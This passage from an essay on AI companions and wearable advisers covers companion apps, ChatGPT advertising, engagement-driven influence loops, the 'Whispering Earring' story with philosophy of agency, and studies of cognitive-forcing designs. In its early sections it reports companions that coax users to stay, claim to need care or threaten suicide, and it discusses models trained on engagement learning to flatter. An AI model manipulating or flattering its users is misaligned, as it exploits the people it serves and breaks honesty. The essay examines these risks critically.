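Other research suggests that the behaviour also occurs outside goodbyes. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people about romantic relationships they had with AI companions as young adults, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. The companions coaxed people to keep talking and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited on social media and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common this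 is. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, found that the five most popular companion apps all used dark patterns (designs that work against the user's interests) to increase spending or use.

These studies show that apps can influence users, but not that the apps learned how from users' responses. After four exchanges, an app has had little chance to learn what works on a new user, and a language model might produce a clingy goodbye because it is imitating romantic fiction. But the experiment suggests that if a company trained a model to make conversations longer, the model would learn to use lines like these even if nobody at the company had thought of them.

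### Who paid for assistants in 2026

Advertising in AI assistants grew quickly in 2026. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, for adults using the free or cheapest paid version of ChatGPT. By the end of August, annualised revenue from the ads had reached $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service and that it reached 89 countries, though The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives 83.

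OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence answers and appear in a separate, labelled space. Advertisers receive totals such as the number of clicks but cannot see conversations. During the test, OpenAI would not show ads to users it believed were under 18, or place them near sensitive topics such as health and politics. Users can dismiss ads, turn off personalisation or pay for a version without ads.

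OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that infers what the user wants over several turns and runs auctions among advertisers. In October the company gave advertisers more tools to measure what their ads achieve, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

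This is already a simple loop in which the system shows an ad, records the reaction and uses it to choose later ads. But it adjusts only the choice of ad, and the user can see which part of the screen is advertising. Extending the loop to the answers would require only a change in policy, not a new sensor. Keeping ads separate from answers would also be harder in an earpiece, which has no screen area to set aside for them. If sponsored advice came in the same voice as ordinary advice, the wearer would need a spoken label to tell them apart, and the book experiment suggests that labels don't help much.

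Makers of wearables mostly charge for hardware and subscriptions. Meta's glasses cost between $300 and $800, according to Bode (2026), and the company planned to charge $20 a month for more than three hours' use of a feature that amplifies the voice of the person in front of the wearer. It paused the plan after complaints, but said some premium features would require a subscription over time. A subscription gives a company less reason to sell influence to sponsors, but the company still has a reason to keep people using the device. Amazon and Meta also have retail and advertising businesses that could benefit from the data their devices collect.

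### One loop, three aims

An influence loop can also help the wearer. Suppose someone asks their companion to get them to walk more. It suggests "ten minutes round the block?" on some days and "your sister is free for a walk" on others, records which suggestion gets them out of the house, and uses that one more often. The four steps are the same as in the shoe shop, but here the wearer chose the goal and would be pleased to learn that the system had achieved it.

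In the salary meeting, the software could be trained to serve a sponsor, like the employer-funded assistant that Donath imagined. It would then learn which lines lead employees to settle for $83,000. If the company instead trained it to maximise use, it might learn lines that make the employee feel clever, whatever their effect on the salary. An honest adviser would learn which lines bring the employee closer to their own goal, such as $87,000 or Fridays off.

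The employee could hear the same sentence in all three cases. In VentureBeat, Rosenberg argues that people may be unable to tell when a wearable has switched from helping them to influencing them. Their trust in a device that usually helps makes the problem worse. Such loops are also difficult to ban, because enforcing a ban would require distinguishing between aims that an outsider can't see.

Even at a well-meaning company, an engineer's choice of what to maximise can determine whether an adviser learns to help honestly or to keep its wearer engaged, because the system can learn only from what it measures. A company that counts accepted suggestions as successes may train its software to suggest whatever the wearer was about to do anyway, and one that counts how pleased the wearer sounds may train it to flatter.

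### Reasons to doubt the loop

Inaccurate mood readings can slow the device's learning. Suppose it can't detect purchases and must infer from voice and pulse whether the wearer liked a suggestion, identifying both likes and dislikes correctly 70% of the time. If wearers actually like the suggestion 10% of the time with one wording and 14% with the other, the device will record 34% and 35.6%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 1.6, and telling the two wordings apart takes about 13,900 trials of each instead of 1,030. That is nearly four years of prompts for one wearer, but less than four hours for 10,000 wearers. Noise therefore protects people much better against a system that learns about each of them separately than against one that pools their data. This calculation assumes that the errors are random, and the noise would not help where the device can observe the purchase itself.

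The effects found in experiments may also shrink in ordinary life. People in a study have set aside time to talk to a chatbot, while a shopper may be in a hurry or already know which shoes they want. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced its $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were complaining that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads. But those ads sit beside the answer, and placement alone also had little effect in the book experiment. The large effect came when the chatbot itself promoted products, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

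Competition could restrain companies if customers notice what they are doing. Meta's customers noticed a new charge and the company backed down. Customers can also easily notice when a companion pressures them to stay as they say goodbye, and a rival could advertise one that lets them leave. Covert promotion is harder to punish because most people in the book experiment never detected it, so a company might gain few customers by offering an honest adviser.

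Users can sometimes defend themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, though it treats harmful sponsored products as an exception. Such a prompt is easy to type before comparing hotels, but less useful to someone in a shop who hears whispered advice they didn't request and doesn't know they need a defence. People may also refuse to wear the devices, and Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) reports that privacy fears could slow their adoption.

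No one has shown that a wearable on sale runs the full loop, in which the device tries to influence its wearer, measures the response and uses the result to improve the next attempt. Some products have parts of it. Amazon's Bee listens all day and, as Slashdot reported, can recommend purchases. According to a Ukrainian guide to AI gadgets, *ШІ гаджети, зроблені у вигляді прикрас, можуть надавати корисні послуги* (Сизов, 2026), the Friend pendant detects its wearer's tone and mood and sends unrequested messages, such as good wishes before an interview.

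Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a device had learned to steer its wearer, because its objective and records are on the company's computers. Researchers could test this by giving identical devices to two groups of actors with the same invented background and shopping list. One group would respond warmly whenever the device mentioned price and coolly when it mentioned quality, and the other group would do the reverse. If the two groups began to receive different suggestions over several weeks, the devices would be adapting to the actors' reactions. To find out whose aim this served, the researchers would also have to check whether the suggestions moved towards products that earned the company money, or just towards arguments that each group seemed to like.

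## Whether constant good advice reduces agency

Many of the dangers of an AI companion come from advice that is wrong, flattering or paid for, and a better companion would remove them. Bad advice can't explain a wearer's loss of agency if the companion is honest, works only for the wearer and usually gives better advice than the wearer could come up with alone.

### The Whispering Earring

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagined an adviser like this in a very short story known as "The Whispering Earring", which he posted in October 2012 under the title *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*. A magic earring whispers to whoever puts it on, and its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it and from then on advises the wearer on decisions. Its advice is not always the best possible, but it is always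 better than what the wearer would have thought of. It aims only at the wearer's own happiness, so it recommends a lazy day at work and an early night if that would make the wearer happiest.

The earring advises on major decisions at first, then on bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it speaks in hisses and clicks that correspond to individual muscle movements, which the wearer learns to obey by reflex. Among the 274 recorded wearers, no one regretted following the earring, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But the priests who prepare their bodies for burial find that the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, has wasted away, while the parts that handle reflexes have grown. A visitor who learns this talks with the earring for two hours, takes it off and advises the city to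 lock it in its deepest vault.

In a follow-up post quoted in the discussion thread *The Whispering Earring (Scott Alexander)*, Alexander explained that the story was about "the dangers of becoming too powerful yourself". Many readers instead take it as a warning about handing decisions to machines. On Alexander's reading, someone who could always see how to get what they wanted would be in the same trouble without the earring. This fits the story's last lines, which suggest that our foolishness keeps our freedom from going to waste.

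Scott Alexander's reply to an early commenter also supports the reading about machines. The commenter saw nothing wrong with the earring, since somebody was living a happy life and it hardly mattered who. Alexander asked whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived much the same life, only better. His question is about being replaced, and it applies much more naturally to an adviser than to a person who has become very capable.

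### The argument in four steps

The story suggests an argument that doesn't depend on magic:

1. To have agency, a person's own judgement must help to produce their actions.
2. When an adviser judges better than a person does, following it is the sensible choice each time.
3. If the person follows it every time, their judgement ends up playing no part in what they do.
4. So a person can lose their agency through a series of sensible choices.

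If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows even if nobody is lazy or deceived. This differs from the usual complaint that people trust machines too much. More accurate advice would reduce the harm from misplaced trust, but it would make this problem worse, because it makes sense to follow a better adviser more often.

The argument that constant good advice reduces agency does not depend on the earring wasting its wearers' brains. That detail may even weaken the story, because a reader can refuse the earring simply to avoid brain damage. A commenter on Scott Alexander's post proposed a subtler device, glasses that make wise choices look attractive. To someone wearing them, salad tastes amazing and people who would be bad to do business with look shady. The wearer judges by how things seem and acts on that judgement every time, but the glasses have largely determined what the judgement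 will be. Having one's judgement involved is therefore not enough for full control of one's life, and anyone making the argument also has to explain what makes a judgement one's own.

### Whether endorsing the advice is enough

In one family of theories, agency depends on whether a person approves of the way they are living. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. He compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings, one of whom hates the craving while the other is glad of it. On Frankfurt's account, the second addict takes the drug freely, even though he couldn't have resisted, because he is acting on the desire he wants to act on. Gerald Dworkin (1988) defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and either accept them or try to change them. He also required that nobody had manipulated the reflection. In one of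 his examples, Odysseus temporarily gives up control for his own reasons, having his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

These theories suggest that the first premise is too demanding, at least if it requires judgement in every action. A wearer who has reflected on living with a companion and is glad to follow its advice may be autonomous, even if they seldom weigh a particular piece of it. A monk who renews his vow of obedience each year is in much the same position.

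But Odysseus's crew untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens, and the monk can leave. A wearer whose neocortex has wasted away can no longer reconsider the arrangement, so by Dworkin's standard they have lost their autonomy. A problem arises long before that stage, because after ten years of good advice a wearer's approval may itself be a product of the advice, even if the adviser is entirely honest. An adviser that always recommends what makes the wearer happiest may lead them to care more about happiness than they once did, and then to approve of the adviser for delivering it.

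Joseph Raz gave a different reason to doubt the first premise. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a person should normally accept an authority if following it helps them act on the reasons they already have better than weighing those reasons themselves would. In the salary meeting, the employee has reasons to do with rent, hours and what a rival firm pays. If the adviser weighs these more accurately than the employee would, an employee who says "eighty-seven" on its word is still acting on their own reasons. Raz added that the authority's instruction should replace the person's weighing, because someone who counted both would be counting the same reasons twice.

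In later work, Raz made explicit that this applies only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. So even a theory designed to explain why following orders can be rational leaves some decisions to the individual, however good the orders are.

### Deferring about right and wrong

Some of the strongest support for the first premise comes from moral questions, where deferring can seem troubling even if the adviser is reliable. Alison Hills (2009) described a woman called Eleanor who enjoys meat and has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it over, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says it is wrong, and she believes it. Sarah McGrath (2009) noted that such deference seems odd, though nobody minds when people defer in the same way about ordinary facts.

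Hills's explanation is that Eleanor lacks understanding. She may correctly believe, or even know, that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out whether the same reasoning covers fish or leather. Hills argued that a good person does what is right because of the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor doesn't know those reasons.

McGrath also pointed out that a moral expert's record is hard to check. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no comparable way to show that a moral adviser was correct. This is a good reason for caution about real advisers, but it can't fully explain the unease, which remains even if we assume, as the story does, that the adviser is always right.

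Prindle Institute (2023), in an essay on a chatbot called Pi, cites Immanuel Kant's view that people must have the courage to use their own understanding. It warns more broadly that running every decision past an AI companion can turn a relationship we control into "one of dependence and servitude". Kant complained in 1784 of people who let a book understand for them, a pastor have a conscience for them and a doctor choose their diet. Today, relying on the doctor seems the least worrying of the three. On Hills's argument, this is because someone who follows good dietary advice without understanding it still gets the benefit, while someone who relies on another person's conscience misses part of the purpose of having one.

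Her objection is also narrower than it may seem. If a companion explains why a remark was cruel, and the wearer follows the explanation and recognises the next cruel remark unaided, the wearer has gained understanding. Eleanor's mistake was to accept the friend's verdict without trying to understand the reasons for it.

### Sensible once and sensible every time

The story gives a reason to doubt the second premise, that following a better adviser is sensible each time. The earring advises its wearers to take it off, so anyone who followed all its advice would do so at once. The wearers who end up obeying its clicks rejected that recommendation, its most important one, and accepted the rest. They may have been sensible to take its advice about each breakfast and still have been mistaken to keep wearing it.

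A person can assess the arrangement separately. One commenter on Scott Alexander's post would wear the earring only a day or two a week, and would take it off for a month if it ever recommended something with no plausible rationale. The wearer would miss some good advice in order to keep using their own judgement.

A small calculation shows why the two assessments can differ. Suppose following an adviser on one decision is worth $20 more than the wearer's own choice, but the missed practice makes every later decision they make alone ten cents worse. If they will make 300 more decisions alone, the missed practice costs them $30, so deciding for themselves would have been better. If they will make only 50, it costs them $5, and following the advice is better. Heavy use therefore makes further use more sensible, because someone who already asks the companion about nearly everything has little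 reason to keep up a skill they will seldom need.

Missing practice does no harm to a wearer who never takes the device off. So the loss of skill, which studies have found in school mathematics, can't be the whole objection to an adviser that never fails. Real advisers do fail, and New Scientist reports that the philosopher Andy Clark, who thinks AI can become part of a person's mind, is concerned about how vulnerable people would be if a power cut or cyberattack made their AI services unavailable.

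The second premise also assumes that there is a best choice for the adviser to find before the person has decided. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to argue that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An employee torn between more money and free Fridays may have no settled preference for software to detect. They may find out by choosing that they care about time more than they thought. If the earpiece chooses for them, they could be content and never learn this.

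People also sometimes want to do things themselves. One commenter on the story asked what the earring could tell someone who wanted to solve a sudoku on their own, and another observed that copying a computer's moves at chess would be "boring, be cheating, or both". An adviser that understood these people would keep quiet. This limits the second premise but doesn't refute it, since few people want to work out every bus route and insurance renewal alone.

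### What is left for judgement to do

The third premise, that constantly following advice leaves no role for judgement, is the easiest to doubt in ordinary use. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher points out that people who carry out a recommendation without understanding it have still decided to defer, for reasons they do understand. If the assistant offers several options, they can also weigh them. The assistant may even help them choose, because people facing too many options can get stuck. Danaher thinks a serious problem arises only when deferring becomes completely automatic.

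Yet people already do many things automatically. Someone who replies "I love you" to their partner without thinking bypasses conscious intention, just as they would by having an app send the message. Danaher calls this the paradox of internal automaticity. Anyone who accepts unthinking habits but objects to AI assistants has to explain the difference.

One possible explanation is that people have more control over their own habits than over a company's software. Danaher is not persuaded, because culture instils many habits too, such as automatic deference to social superiors. The explanation is stronger if it also considers how habits form. A driver who brakes without thinking first learned to brake by paying attention, and the habit retains what they learned. The driver can also notice that they brake too late and retrain themselves. In the earring's final stage, the wearer's only habit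 is obedience. The earring directs every new movement, and the wearer has no way to notice a mistake.

Automatic behaviour can also free people for better things. Danaher quotes the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who argued in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking about them. Nicholas Carr, a critic of automation, replies that people who stop thinking about small matters may lose the ability to think about large ones. Danaher takes a position between the two. He is happy for software to track his budget, because the task is a minor part of his life and matters only for its result. He would avoid assistance with a task that is valuable in itself if the loss of ability was likely to spread and the practical benefit was slight.

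The kind of help also matters. Danaher cites the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between tools that complement a skill and tools that compete with it. Skilled abacus users can still do sums without one because they have learned to picture the beads, whereas people who lose a calculator are no better at arithmetic than before they had it.

The board game Go is a good test because its players now have advisers much stronger than any human. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* describes how such victories led people to rethink their own moves. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that players made better and more original moves after AI surpassed them.

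This is strong evidence that people can use a superior adviser for years and still improve. But professionals study with the programs and then play without them, so they use their own judgement in every match. A wearer who hears advice all day is more like a player who gets the program's advice during the match. Ashe Vazquez Nunez, who has written about Go players and AI, similarly regards personal notes and flashcards as part of an extended mind but sees Go AI as meaningfully different.

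The third premise is therefore true only of a wearer who follows advice on nearly everything and hardly ever goes without it. A device designed for all-day wear makes that habit easier to form than a desktop program does, but not inevitable.

### Whether the adviser could be part of the person

The idea of an extended mind leads to a more radical objection. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there, much as other people consult their memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is literally part of Otto's mind. *Enacting Media* lists the conditions for this as reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility, and an earpiece could meet all three.

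Clark (2025) applies the idea to generative AI. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, he says that outside information counts as part of a person's mind if it is "properly integrated with the stuff known by the bio-core", and expects personalised AI to make such integration routine. If a companion is part of its wearer's mind, its judgement is partly the wearer's own. Following it would not end the wearer's agency, just as relying on memory does not.

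The comparison with Otto is weak in one respect: Otto had accepted the notebook's contents as true before he relied on them, while a companion's advice is new to the wearer each time. Clark and Chalmers mentioned Otto's past endorsement as a feature of the case but were unsure whether it was essential. In this respect, the advice is more like a friend's remark than a notebook entry. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) likewise argues that generative AI is closer to social thinking than to a classic extension of the mind.

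Clark also puts the human at the centre of extended thinking, saying that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element" (quoted in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*). That description fits an employee who uses a companion to remember what a rival pays, but not a wearer who moves in response to the earring's clicks, because the earring is then the active element.

A tool that extends the mind may still leave its user with less to do. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) approach AI from the perspective of extended cognition in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, but warn that it is likely to substitute for students' own thinking.

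Some readers of Alexander's story go further and argue that the earring preserves its wearers. A wearer with almost no neocortex still leads a coherent human life, so something must be storing their memories, tastes and plans, and the earring is the only candidate. On this view, the person has gradually moved from the brain into the earring, which is a kind of prosthesis. A commenter on the original post compared it to stories by Greg Egan in which people carry a jewel that learns to predict the brain's responses and eventually replaces it. If the comparison holds, the third premise is false, because the person's judgement continues in the earring.

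But Egan's jewel succeeds when its predictions match what the brain would have done. The earring's advice is always better than the wearer's own ideas, so it must often differ from them. Something that pursues a person's goals more skilfully than they do would need to know them very well, but this doesn't make it the same person. The parasitic worm Alexander described in the comments would also fit that description. The story also suggests that the earring has a mind of its own, since the visitor can question it for two hours.

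People often welcome help that changes their decisions. Someone with attention deficit disorder may choose more wisely on medication and regard that as the truer version of themselves. The earring's defenders can fairly cite such cases to show that making better choices than before is no sign that someone has lost themselves. But medication helps the patient decide, and they still have to work out whether to take a job and can get it wrong, whereas the earring works this out for its wearer.

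Writing about real AI raises similar questions. *Instrumental succession* argues that humans and AI have already begun to merge, on terms that a few powerful people and organisations are setting, often without much deliberation. Even a person who could survive such a merger would have good reason to care who sets the terms.

### Koralus's dilemma

A person can also lose agency by refusing help. Koralus expects modern life, and AI in particular, to confront people with more choices than they can handle. Someone who has to compare job offers, pensions and medical treatments without assistance may become ineffective and eventually lose faith in their ability to run their own life. But if they let software frame their choices, they may lose their autonomy, because the priorities that steer their life may no longer be their own. Koralus calls this prospect "autocomplete for life".

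Koralus compares an adviser that steers people only towards what is good for them, as the earring does, to nudges, which change how a choice looks without removing any options. An employer might, for example, enrol all its staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out. Koralus's main objection is that even a good default suits a particular set of circumstances. When final-salary pensions were common, workers could safely leave the planning to their employers. Pensions then changed, and people who had never had to plan were badly prepared. A new default may help them now while again keeping them from learning to plan, and Koralus thinks that learning matters more than the immediate benefit.

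An adviser that personalises everything also makes it harder for people to criticise its advice together. Colleagues with the same pension default can discuss whether it is a bad one, but if each of them gets different private advice, they have no shared experience to complain about.

These objections are strong against real systems, whose picture of the world can go out of date, but they don't apply to the magic earring, which adapts perfectly to every change. A critic of the earring has to rely on the point about discovering one's values, or argue that learning has value even for someone who will never need what they learned.

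Koralus proposes an adviser that asks questions, like a good philosophy tutor. It would aim to help people reach what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever relevant questions they considered next.

In one of Koralus's examples, a student believes that knowledge is true belief with a good justification. A tutor asks about a person who looks at a stopped watch at noon, when it happens to show twelve. Most people conclude that this person doesn't know the time, and so revise their view of knowledge. Although the tutor prompted the change, the new view is the student's own, because the student reached it by their own standards and could have answered differently.

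Koralus doesn't expect people to consider every question, since nobody has time to. They need to respond to good questions when these come up, and it helps if their surroundings make it easy to choose things they would stand by. Someone who has stocked their fridge carefully can eat whatever they find in it. A hurried customer on a food delivery app might order fish and vegetables and be happy with that on reflection, but a large banner about the most popular dish could sway them by making them afraid of missing out.

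On the evening before the salary meeting, an adviser of this sort might ask, "Would you take eighty-five with Fridays off?" The employee would have to answer, and might discover that money isn't what they want most. But questions can steer people too. An adviser that asked ten questions about pay and none about hours would push the employee towards money without recommending anything. Koralus acknowledges that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, so he requires the adviser itself to aim at the truth, which is hard for an employee to check. Questions also take time, and the employee has little once the manager is waiting for a reply.

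Koralus's test gives a mixed result when applied to the earring. A judgement passes if it would survive further questions, even if it has never faced any. The earring's wearers never regret its advice, so many of the early judgements they take from it could pass. They would fail the test only at the later stage, when they no longer form judgements that a question could change.

### Once everyone else has one

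Koralus also thinks that the pressure to use AI advisers will be greatest where people compete with others who have adopted them. Donath expected the same of earpieces in conversation. Suppose an adviser is worth $2,000 in a salary negotiation to whichever side has it. The agreed salary would then be:

| | Manager has no adviser | Manager has an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Employee has no adviser | $85,000 | $83,000 |
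| Employee has an adviser | $87,000 | $85,000 |

Using a device gains the employee $2,000 and saves the manager $2,000, whatever the other does. If both therefore use one, the salary returns to $85,000, but each now pays for a device, shares their conversations with its maker and gets less practice at negotiating. Neither can stop alone without losing money. In *beyond the machine*, Chimero sees this logic in the rush to join in with AI, where "You only lose if you don't play" has become the rule.

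Danaher warned in 2018 against portraying users of AI assistants as helpless, because nobody has a legal or moral duty to use one and people can judge for themselves whether its choices have made them happy. That argument was fair for an app that recommends films, since someone who deletes it gives up very little, but it is less reassuring when refusing to use an assistant costs $2,000 a year.

Raz's theory of autonomy helps explain what is wrong with this situation, even though no one forces the employee to do anything. He held that an autonomous person needs an adequate range of options, and imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, but has no important choices. An employee who could pick any brand of earpiece, but couldn't get a decent job without one, would be in a similar but much milder position.

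Pressure to adopt a tool doesn't by itself show that the tool reduces agency. Hardly anyone can get an office job without being able to read and use email, and both let people do far more than they could otherwise. The pressure matters more for a constant adviser because the natural remedy for weakening judgement is to take the device off for a while, which people can't do if they would fall too far behind others without it. They might still take it off when they aren't competing, such as when talking to a sister.

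### Four cases

Some decisions seem much better suited to machine advice than others, even when the adviser is reliable. A driver follows spoken directions to a hotel. A woman goes to hospital because her watch has detected a dangerous heart rhythm. A man who has hurt a friend repeats an apology that his AI companion wrote. A woman marries Sam rather than Alex because her AI companion correctly predicts that she will be happier with Sam.

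| Case | Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Serving one's own reasons (Raz) | Moral understanding (Hills) | Value of doing it oneself (Danaher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route guidance | Fine if the driver approves | Fine | Not at stake | Little |
| Medical alarm | Fine if she approves | Fine, and urgent | Not at stake | Little |
| Scripted apology | Fine if he approves | Doubtful | Missing if he can't say what he did wrong | High |
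| Choice of spouse | Fine if she approves | Doubtful, since deciding for herself may matter more | Mostly not at stake | High |

A person might sincerely approve of deferring in all four cases, so endorsement can't explain why the apology seems worse than the directions. It does explain what would be wrong if the driver hated taking directions but could no longer stop.

Raz's theory handles these cases better. The driver wants to reach the hotel and the woman with the alarm wants to live, and both are more likely to succeed by following the device than by working things out themselves. The alarm also protects all her later choices. Raz makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, and marriage is plausibly one of them.

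Hills's theory gives a reason to worry about the apology in particular. To apologise properly, the man has to know what he did wrong, but his companion can give him an accurate sentence even if he has no idea. Danaher reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on Evan Selinger, who argues that some messages are valuable because the sender is consciously thinking of the other person. Software may as well send a text saying that someone has arrived safely, since the text only has to be true, but an apology also requires that kind of thought. Danaher doesn't conclude that help with such messages is always wrong. Someone who schedules affectionate messages in advance may mean every word, and the man could think hard about what he did and then use his companion's wording because it is clearer than his own.

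The choice of spouse is the hardest of the four, because people have always had help with it. In many families parents propose a match and the couple decide, and plenty of these couples are happy with the result. A companion that suggested Sam and left the woman to get to know him would be doing much the same. But if she marries him only because of the prediction, she can give Sam no other reason for her choice. Even if the prediction is right and they are both happy, he could reasonably wish that she had made the choice herself.

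## Designs and laws that could protect the wearer's judgement

A companion could ask the woman what she thinks of Sam before it gives its prediction. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about a question before they can take the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors may use a checklist or a pause to make themselves think before giving a diagnosis.

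### Answering before the advice arrives

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing on 199 people. The participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in three meals out of four. In some rounds its suggestion appeared at once, with an explanation. In others, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The results for finding the ingredient when the AI was wrong were:

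| How the advice arrived | Followed the wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| At once, with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| After a forcing step | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs undid some of the harm, but people still did much better on these meals without the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so simply making people wait may work about as well as making them answer first.

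Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, compared with 42% for people who had no AI. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing lowered people's success from roughly 72% to 67% on the meals where the AI was right. If those rough figures hold, forcing improves decisions only when the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that was wrong less often, forcing would protect people's independence but make their decisions somewhat less accurate.

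People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong.

Newer trials use language models, whose advice comes with fluent reasons. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was often bad, and they varied how it was presented. When it conflicted with people's first answers to the logic questions, they responded as follows:

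| Version of the advice | Relied on good advice | Resisted bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to check it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With an argument but no stated answer | 58% | 63% |

Having to answer first was not enough, since people who saw the plain version still followed more than half of the bad advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between using good advice and resisting bad advice, but not for the beans. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see constantly. A wearer who heard "remember to check this" 20 times a day would probably stop noticing it within a week.

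The wording of a forcing question matters too, and people are poor judges of which wording helps. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with deliberate errors. People asked to identify a plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people asked to imagine changing one of its steps. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no question, and in another analysis the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback. Participants rated the question about changing a step as more helpful.

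### Making people do some of the work

*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind, tested a chatbot that became fully available only after its user had made an effort. In the study, 398 people wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. Some had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. Others began with a tutor-like assistant and could switch to the ordinary chatbot once their draft contained a position and an argument for it.

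Text copied from the AI made up 27% of the essays in the second group, compared with 47% in the first. The second group spent longer writing but were quicker at a later task, checking passages for errors, so their total time was not significantly different. They also asked the AI more questions. Fewer than half of those who unlocked the ordinary chatbot went on to use it.

A delay alone reduced copying just as much. Su and colleagues gave a third group the ordinary chatbot at the same times as the second group, regardless of what they had written by then, and AI text made up 25% of their essays. This suggests the wait mattered more than the test of effort. But over a third of the delayed group finished without ever getting the chatbot, which makes the comparison less clear.

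An obstacle can also make people feel more involved without improving their thinking. Chen and Gero (2026) tested six obstacles on 24 people in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. One made users draft their own reply before the chatbot gave its answer, and another blurred the answer unless they held down four keys at once. All six made writing slower and more laborious, but also made people feel that the result was more their own. Holding down keys doesn't help anyone understand a topic, so a feeling of ownership is weak evidence that a person has assessed the advice.

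### Who bears the burden

The case for friction is strongest when a person would otherwise never find out what they think. An employee who has to name a figure before hearing the AI's may discover that they don't have one. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) go further and propose having several AIs disagree openly, so that the user has to settle the argument. They have not tested this on users.

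All of these designs are hard to use in a live conversation. Whispered advice already arrives a little late, which leaves no time for a forcing question. The device could ask its questions the evening before a meeting, then during the meeting supply only facts or wait for the wearer to tap before advising. The evidence for friction comes from people at screens, so nobody knows how well this would work.

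Friction also has drawbacks, and the right amount varies between people. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of six designers, some adapted to the obstacles by developing their own ideas first. Another, who had copied the AI's output word for word when there were no obstacles, rejected them outright.

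Forcing may give the most help to the people who need it least. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at choosing the best replacement when the AI was wrong. Other people improved less, and their improvement could have been due to chance.

The objection is most serious for people with disabilities. Someone with memory loss should not have to guess their neighbour's name before the device will supply it. A sensible compromise would be for the device to give names and dates at once and keep the forcing questions for advice about what to want. The software would sometimes confuse the two, since a fact such as "your rival pays eighty-seven" also pushes the wearer towards a goal. Letting wearers choose the settings would help, although the people most inclined to defer might be the most likely to turn the questions off.

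### The Pen

Another approach is to limit when the device is on. Tussa and Heredia (2026), in *The Pen*, describe a pen-shaped prototype that sits behind the ear and has a camera, a microphone and a speaker. The wearer puts it on for a task and takes it off to end the session. During the session, the wearer presses it to take a picture or holds it down to ask a question, and hears a spoken answer. The device vibrates to show what it is doing.

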